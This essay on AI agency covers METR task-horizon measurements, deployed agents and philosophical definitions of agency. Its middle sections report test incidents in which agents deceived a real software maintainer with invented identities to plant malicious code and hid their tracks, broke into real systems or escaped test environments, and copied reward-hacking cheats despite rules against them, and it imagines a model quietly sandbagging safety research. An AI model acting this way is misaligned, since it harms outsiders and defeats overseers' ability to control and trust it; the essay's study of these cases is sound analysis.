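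For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

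The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Agents then attempted the same tasks several times each, and a program scored their work.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve (a logistic curve) to each agent's passes and fails:

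p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. METR picks the h and β that fit each agent's results best.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, both invented numbers. A one-hour task is four doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 4 = −2.4 and the chance of success is about 92%. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the chance is about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, or at odds of four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours.

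| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

In the example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in real models. The table also shows that an employer can't safely leave an agent with a 16-hour horizon unsupervised on every shorter task. This agent fails about one in twelve tasks that would take a person an hour. By the same formula, it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes. Even that figure would be guesswork for a real agent, because measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, according to a later METR post by one of the paper's main authors.

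According to the same post, the horizon is the amount of human work an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. It is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself, but agents usually finish that work much faster than people do.

An agent with a 50% chance of success at its time horizon seems to face a mixture of tasks that it can nearly always do and tasks that it can hardly ever do, rather than an even chance on each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Running an agent again after it fails may therefore help less than the 50% figure suggests.

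### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, the 2019 model that could not say who was president in 1880, had a horizon of about two seconds. METR keeps a running record in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These are some of its estimates since GPT-4, using a later set of 228 tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
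| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

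That is much faster than the doubling every seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month one by ten. The speed-up was visible before the new tasks were introduced. When METR moved to 228 tasks, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

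In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of one working week would be near the top of her range, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks from the one she had in mind.

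For the earliest models, a critic would be nearly right to call this progress nothing but better prediction. Kwa and colleagues write that tasks of under a minute test the knowledge a programmer needs and do not require agency. For example, anyone who knows that shell scripts end in ".sh" can pick one out of a list. GPT-2's two seconds and the first part of the trend come from questions like this. The longer tasks require the agent to find things out, try something and see whether it worked. An agent that adapts to its mistakes is choosing how to do the task, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and use of tools.

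### How much do the criticisms change?

The time horizons of recent models are much less certain than those of older ones, because METR has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, so a model that passes most of the long ones would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60.

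The choice of curve also affects the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing sweeping conclusions from 14 tasks and notes an odd result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because its failures on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down.

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A METR researcher counted those failures as successes for every task under 15 minutes, which only improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve fitted to the results no longer had to account for those failures, so it could be steeper and fall to 50% at a shorter task length. In the same analysis for METR, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and as much as doubled their 80% horizons.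 Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7.

The human completion times are also uncertain, because people differ a lot in how quickly they work and METR's average counts only those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with these uncertainties included. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might matter more.

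Nguyen and Fithian question the use of human time as a scale for task difficulty. They used which AI systems passed each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then compared this with the time the task takes a person. Difficulty rises steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. They don't challenge the exponential growth, but they see no reason why longer tasks should stay on the same line. Another flat stretch could make the horizon rise sharply with little change in underlying ability.

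These are good reasons to ignore the difference between a 12-hour and a 16-hour horizon. They cast little doubt on the overall trend, because going from two seconds to a 40-hour week is a 72,000-fold increase. If the newest figure were five times too high, the true horizon would still be a full working day. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also in the middle of the range, well below current models' horizons.

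The more serious limitation is that these are software and research tasks. The METR author's post reports that horizons for using a computer by sight, clicking through windows as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen badly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that across a broad range of paid work, the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an AI system will succeed at it. So the claim that agents can do a week's work is fair for well-specified software jobs but may be badly wrong for bookkeeping.

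### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included tasks whose results are hard to check. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs really useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

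The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was good, by which time the model is obsolete. Models have therefore had far more practice at work that a program can check in seconds.

METR's result is better evidence for the critics than the Tower of Hanoi, because working out what is worth measuring is closer to what people usually mean by making a decision than fixing a bug is. But a system that decides poorly is still making decisions. The critics' argument was also supposed to hold for any such system, however good it gets, and a new model could overturn METR's result next spring.

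### Agents at their developers' own offices

Office work is messier than a benchmark, where someone has written clear instructions and removed whatever would make the task unfair. Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks for "messiness", which includes things like limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length.

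AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do the work of the companies' own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

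According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a second report, in November, found that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models efficiently. OpenAI's researchers evidently still find the agents useful, since some use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on them.

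The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and compares them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Matched model by model, the converted horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes).

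Part of this gap probably comes from comparing different things. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from another index, not a METR measurement. The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI and Google time tasks by their own experienced staff, they will measure a horizon several times shorter than METR would for an equally capable agent. But it would be hard to explain a factor of 33 this way, let alone 177, and Naam is surely right that clear instructions and automatic marking make agents look more capable than they are.

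Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 point the same way. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. (A heavily redacted METR study of Anthropic, which Newsroom America also mentions, was more dramatic and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.)

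The 88% is probably the best single number for somebody who doubts that agents work by themselves, but it is less clear what it is evidence against. A developer counts as having steered a change whether they typed one correction halfway through or threw away the agent's first three attempts. In either case the agent may have taken hundreds of steps that nobody looked at. The remaining 12% of changes went through without either kind of help, at a company where a bad change can affect a billion people.

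### Email, roads and theorems

Outside software companies, some AI agents now act for people who have no idea how they work. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user has connected, without waiting for a request each time. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Dots on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026).

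The number of accounts doesn't measure how often these agents get things right. But the emails they send go out whether they are good or bad, and their purchases cost money. If acting on its own means acting without sign-off, a user who has connected a bank card will readily accept that an agent can do it.

Driverless cars have a longer record, which includes injuries. The argument is supposed to cover them too, because although they don't run on a chatbot, they rely on networks that learned to recognise lanes and pedestrians from examples. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) describes the company's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but over that many miles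 it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Nobody has time to approve a Waymo car's lane changes one by one. Once the passenger has chosen a destination, the car chooses how to get there, braking for a cyclist whom neither the passenger nor the engineers knew about. It also makes mistakes of its own. On 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several of them had driven into a closed construction zone and one had tried to get round the highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. Restricting the cars' behaviour would make little sense if they didn't act.

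The largest jobs that agents have finished are in mathematics. In October 2026 Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof by humans runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did this in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments. A month earlier Anthropic had published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, with one researcher in charge.

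The agents don't need enormous horizons to finish these projects, which would have taken people far longer than a working week, because a proof breaks up into thousands of smaller statements and a computer can check each one. Suppose the invented agent with the 16-hour horizon works on a piece that would take a person an hour. It succeeds 92% of the time, and when it fails, the checker rejects the result and the agent tries again. If the attempts were independent, three would be enough in more than 99.9% of cases. Real attempts aren't independent, as Nguyen and Fithian's 83% shows, so the agent would fail on some pieces every time, and somebody would have to split them up or pass them to another agent. But the checker keeps a mistake from spoiling everything after it, which was the worry behind LeCun's formula.

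People had also already proved both theorems, so the agents did not have to judge what was worth proving, a task they did poorly in METR's tests. One researcher could not have approved every step taken by dozens of agents in 11 days, so the researcher's role was more like that of an editor with a large staff than that of someone using a calculator.

### Why turn a predictor into an agent?

All these systems could have been designed only to give advice. Waymo could sell a device that tells the driver when to brake, and a language model can suggest an email for its user to send. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could and probably should work this way. He was reviewing the Singularity Institute, an organisation that warned of AI systems pursuing goals harmful to people, and he thought it had overlooked the difference between a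 tool and an agent.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky described a tool as software that calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the answer to a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the user free to ignore it or ask for one that avoids tolls. Every program he knew of either worked as a tool or could easily be set up as one, so he saw no reason why a much more intelligent program should be different.

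On this account, the tool and the agent can contain the same predictor. The designers choose whether a person decides to act on its output or the system acts on it directly. The claim that AI systems only advise and never act may accurately describe a product, but that reflects how the company chose to sell it, which the company can change with an update.

Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher, argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that most companies would stop having a person approve every action. His argument is about competition and doesn't assume that software has desires, despite the "want" in the title. One of his reasons is economic, since a person who has to read and approve everything is slow and costs money. If a job takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals take 100 minutes, and for many jobs it would be quicker to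 do the work by hand. A company that leaves the person out will be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't, at least while the mistakes cost less than the approvals.

Besides expecting agents to be more profitable than tools, Gwern expected them to be more intelligent, because they can choose what to look up, which experiment to run and how to use their computing time, and can learn from the results. A tool is limited to what people give it. A developer who wanted only a very good adviser would therefore still have a reason to build an agent.

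Developments since then have mostly supported Gwern's view. Developers now train models inside agent loops, and OpenAI's researchers would be unlikely to run up bills of $23,000 a day for software that only made suggestions. But the kind of tool Karnofsky described is still in use. At Google DeepMind, a person was still involved in seven of every eight code changes, presumably because the code would have been worse otherwise. Gwern's economic argument depends on how often the agent is right, and where it is wrong half the time, paying someone to check its work is well worth the money.

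The measurements are therefore stronger evidence for some kinds of "acting on its own" than for others. Self-driving cars and personal agents act without sign-off every day, and no plausible correction to METR's curve would change that. The longer METR tasks are strong evidence that agents choose the means, since a few paragraphs of instructions can't spell out a week of work, and an agent that didn't respond to its results would have little chance of finishing. These tasks probably also require agents to set subgoals. But METR scores what an agent produces, regardless of whether its intermediate aims were obvious or unexpected, so a time horizon is a poor measure of how far agents set unexpected ones.

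A longer time horizon is no evidence that an AI agent has goals of its own. METR wrote the tasks, Waymo's passengers entered the addresses, and two companies chose the theorems. An agent with a ten-year horizon could still spend all of that time on a task a person gave it.

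## When an agent does something nobody asked for, has it acted on its own?

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger during a task that didn't call for deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, had asked it to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise.

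According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran exercises of this kind 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, the agent tried to reach the data by getting malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity.

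The maintainer refused. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

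### What people supplied and what the agent supplied

People did much to make this possible. AISI's staff set the goal, gave the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. They didn't tell it to leave strangers alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. In some runs, their mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible within its intended limits. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened. AISI accepts that its choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

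The agent came up with the deception itself. Nobody had told it about the project or its maintainer, or suggested inventing people. It found the project by searching for software that matched the theme of the exercise. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent went outside the exercise even though it had the instructions needed to solve it as intended.

It is less clear whether the agent chose to deceive a *real* person. It referred to its targets as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, describes the agent as having "decided" on this route but calls it uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. If the agent mistook them for characters, that would matter for blame, but the attempt would still be an action, just as an actor who fires a real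 gun believing it is a prop has still fired it.

### Replaying the incident

In a further study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agent would have stopped if it had known more. Their full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, and AISI (2026) published a summary in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

During a long task, an agent's record gets too long for the model to read, so the harness has the model replace it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly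 whether the attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

So information about harm made no visible difference to what Mythos 5 did, while an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. This is awkward for AISI, which could have issued such a prohibition in July but did not. The prohibition's three failures are also worrying.

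The gap between what the model answered and what it did gives the critics some support. An agent that gives the right answer about harm when asked, and then ignores it while working, looks more like a system with two learned habits, one for answering questions and one for finishing tasks, than like a person weighing a decision. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Five other models also often attacked after giving the right answer about harm. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, though, just three models showed a clear gap, including Mythos 5.

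The researchers also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and found that many were not evidence. In 17% of its answers it argued that a proper exercise would never have it attack an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed it to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that helped to complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data to confirm it. If they are right, the bad arguments were a learned pattern that kept the agent working towards its goal.

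### "It did what it was told"

A less dramatic reading of the incident is that the agents followed their orders and the people who set up the test were at fault. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* comes close to this reading, saying that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but that it is easy enough to set them up to run an attack. Halpern would presumably have agreed, since he attributed whatever a military robot does to its programmer or commander.

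The reading works best for one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, three of them disclosed that month, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left them connected by mistake. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the testers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The agent couldn't reach the fictional company, so it found the real site and broke into that. Like a removal firm that gets the wrong address and empties a stranger's house, the agent acted, but its instructions explain most of what it did.

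This reading fits OpenAI's disclosures much less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its existing tests had missed. The next day OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into another company's systems. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) notes that no human directed the intrusion and that the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. People had set the test, but they had also isolated the test environment to keep the models inside it.

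An agent can pursue the goal it was given and still choose the means itself. If a shopkeeper sends an assistant out for change and the assistant takes it from the till next door, the assistant has in one sense done what the shopkeeper asked, but the theft was the assistant's idea.

One way to test the deflationary reading is to compare different models in the same setup. If the setup explained everything, changing the model should have made little difference, but in the original runs it seems to have made a large one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

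However, these runs weren't a clean comparison. One agent had posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and had left behind accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to another. Some of the other models may also have lacked the skill to misbehave in this way.

Järviniemi and colleagues made a better comparison with 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each gave the agent a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

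| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
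| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

On the same set of challenges, models ranged from making no attempts to making attempts in most runs, so the setup can't be the whole explanation. The zeros should be read with caution. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, and it might try more often if the attack were easier. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so their results may not carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which makes its 32% attempt rate hard to interpret.

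These doubts matter a great deal to anyone deciding which model to trust, but less here. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5 came from the model, whether Opus 5.5 held back because it had scruples or because it was suspicious.

The comparison shows only that the model contributed something, not that it chose anything. Two thermostats with different settings will also behave differently in the same room, and nobody thinks either of them made a choice. The original run is better evidence of choice. A thermostat doesn't try a second way of heating the house when the boiler fails, but the agent reacted to a public challenge by covering up what it had done and looking for a way to continue.

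AISI is still responsible for leaving the agent on the open internet without proper supervision, even though the deception was something the agent did.

### Copying a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents copied and acted at the same time, although the argument that AI only matches patterns treats these as alternatives. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Their instructions forbade them to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

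Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

This is a very clear case of following a pattern. The example in the model's input changed, while its parameters stayed the same and every agent's instructions included the rule against cheating.

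One explanation Vaid offers for the effect is that the accepted label works as permission. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but 68% did when the record included an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated.

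The other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. Correct code always failed, and the teammate's code was an example of something that passed. This would explain why 34% of agents still cheated in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats those agents saw. Both explanations probably apply.

In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code rather than pasting in the code it had seen. They picked up an approach from the example and carried it out themselves, in a task where they could read files, write code and run the tests before submitting.

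When a driver follows the car in front through a red light, copying the other driver and running the light are the same act, and the driver did it. Similarly, a critic who explains the cheating by Vaid's agents as imitation may be right about why they broke the rule, but that doesn't show that they did nothing.

Here too, the result depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. These results aren't a reliable ranking of companies, because Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments also covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

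A warning from an honest teammate also reduced cheating. When the record showed the cheat without a label, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 of 84 did after a teammate posted a warning in the team chat. A warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% still cheated. An agent that follows examples this readily is easy to lead astray, which is a good reason to supervise it but weak evidence that it can't act on its own.

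### Doing less than it was asked

The agents in all these cases were trying to complete a task or pass a check. An agent could also depart from its instructions by doing too little. Suppose a company gives a model pairs of equally hard coding tasks and describes one task in each pair as safety research. On the tasks described as safety research, the model abandons working solutions and invents obstacles, without admitting that it is doing worse work.

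Following instructions wouldn't explain this behavior, since the model would be doing less than it was told. Its performance would also depend on the stated purpose of the work. That counts against calling the behavior a malfunction, as a critic might, because a fault such as a worn clutch doesn't vary with the purpose of the trip.

Perhaps the model would associate the words "safety research" with text in which people do such work badly. The pattern would then come from pretraining. The company could check this by testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the gap appeared only afterwards, pretraining alone couldn't explain it.

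The model might instead be acting on ethical doubts about the work, some of which could be reasonable, for example if the task was to teach other models to evade monitors. Even then, an open refusal would be better. When an employee refuses an assignment on principle, the manager can find somebody else. Quietly doing it badly may leave the manager thinking that the idea didn't work, and in safety research that could lead people to drop a method that would have protected them.

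### Which kinds of acting on its own?

The real cases differ mainly in whether the agents chose subgoals.

| Case | Acting without sign-off | Choosing the means | Choosing subgoals | Having ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
| Opus 4.7 and the real website | Yes | Yes | Barely: the testers had named the target | No evidence |
| OpenAI's models that left their test environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
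| Agents in Vaid's teams | Yes | Yes | Debatable | No evidence |

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of choosing a subgoal. Nobody had specified the intermediate aim of winning a particular stranger's approval, and AISI did not anticipate that an agent would target real people. Vaid's agents are harder to classify. They seem to have stopped trying to solve the problem and tried to pass the check instead, but the check was part of the task. The problems also came from ImpossibleBench, an existing set in which no correct solution can pass every test.

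None of these cases shows any sign that the agents had final goals of their own. AISI concludes that Mythos 5 was trying to finish its task. On his Substack, thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI's long-running models escaped their restrictions, it was mostly to report that they had finished what people asked for. He adds that this only seems like good news, because an agent that escaped for some other reason might not tell anyone. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, though that is hardly evidence that hidden cases exist.

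The imagined model that quietly does worse on safety research would be harder to classify, because it would be working against the goal people gave it. If it did this because of ethical doubts, it would have an aim other than the task, perhaps to avoid harm. But that aim would very likely have come from its training, and goals that come from training don't count as ends of its own under the definition used here. Some philosophers would reject that definition, since people also get most of their values from outside themselves.

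## What do philosophers require of an agent, and do AI systems meet it?

Philosophers mostly agree that an agent is something that can act, but they disagree about what acting requires. Some definitions are broad enough to include earthquakes, while the strictest exclude every computer program in use today.

Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a system is an agent at all, and whether a particular piece of behaviour was something the agent did or something that happened to it, like the kick when a doctor taps a knee. Philosophers have written far more about the second question because they mostly studied healthy adults, whose status as agents was never in doubt. With a computer program, one has to start by asking whether it is an agent at all.

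### Definitions that nearly everything meets

The most permissive definition comes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom van Lier quotes in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*. In 2004 they defined an agent as a system within an environment that starts a change in it, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. They accepted that by this standard a man is no different from an earthquake. They wanted to show that artificial systems can take part in moral situations, and a definition that required a mind would have ruled that out.

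The definition in the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, requires slightly more. The 2020 edition describes an agent as something that receives percepts (whatever its sensors pick up) and implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. This lets the textbook compare very different designs in the same terms. A coding agent qualifies because its percepts are the request, the files and the test results, its actions are tool calls, and the policy π(a | h) is a version of the function that returns probabilities. A thermostat also qualifies. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object in *Defining Agency* that definitions of this kind use words like "perceive" and "act" without explaining them, so such definitions can't help anyone who doubts that a system acts.

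Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have any inner life or can bear moral responsibility. A company that advertises an "AI agent" and a philosopher who denies that its product is an agent may therefore just mean different things by the word.

In 2023 Floridi described ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". He thinks engineers have built systems that can act successfully without understanding anything. Floridi agrees with critics like Harper that ChatGPT understands nothing, but he still calls it an agent, which is a problem for the argument that AI cannot act. Van Lier replies that ChatGPT produced meaningful text only together with a person who wrote the prompt and checked the result, so the two acted as a pair, and it was the pair that was intelligent. This describes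 the chatbots of 2023 well, but not an agent that runs tests all night while its user sleeps.

Van Lier also objects that if earthquakes are agents, "agent" means little more than "cause". This seems right, so showing that AI systems meet Floridi and Sanders's definition doesn't answer the critics, who never denied that these systems have effects.

### Goals that help to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. He called this the intentional stance. Dung adopts it as a minimal test in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, and a system can pass without any deeper mental state behind its behaviour. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code, but a player can often predict it by assuming that the program wants to capture the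 queen. Saying that a pocket calculator wants correct answers doesn't help in the same way, because the calculator has no state it keeps returning to when something gets in its way.

AI agents do well on this test. Someone who assumed that the maze agent wanted to reach the goal square would predict that it would fetch the key to a locked door, though not that it would pick up useless keys. Piper's advice to expect Claude to do what a smart and motivated person would do is an everyday use of the intentional stance.

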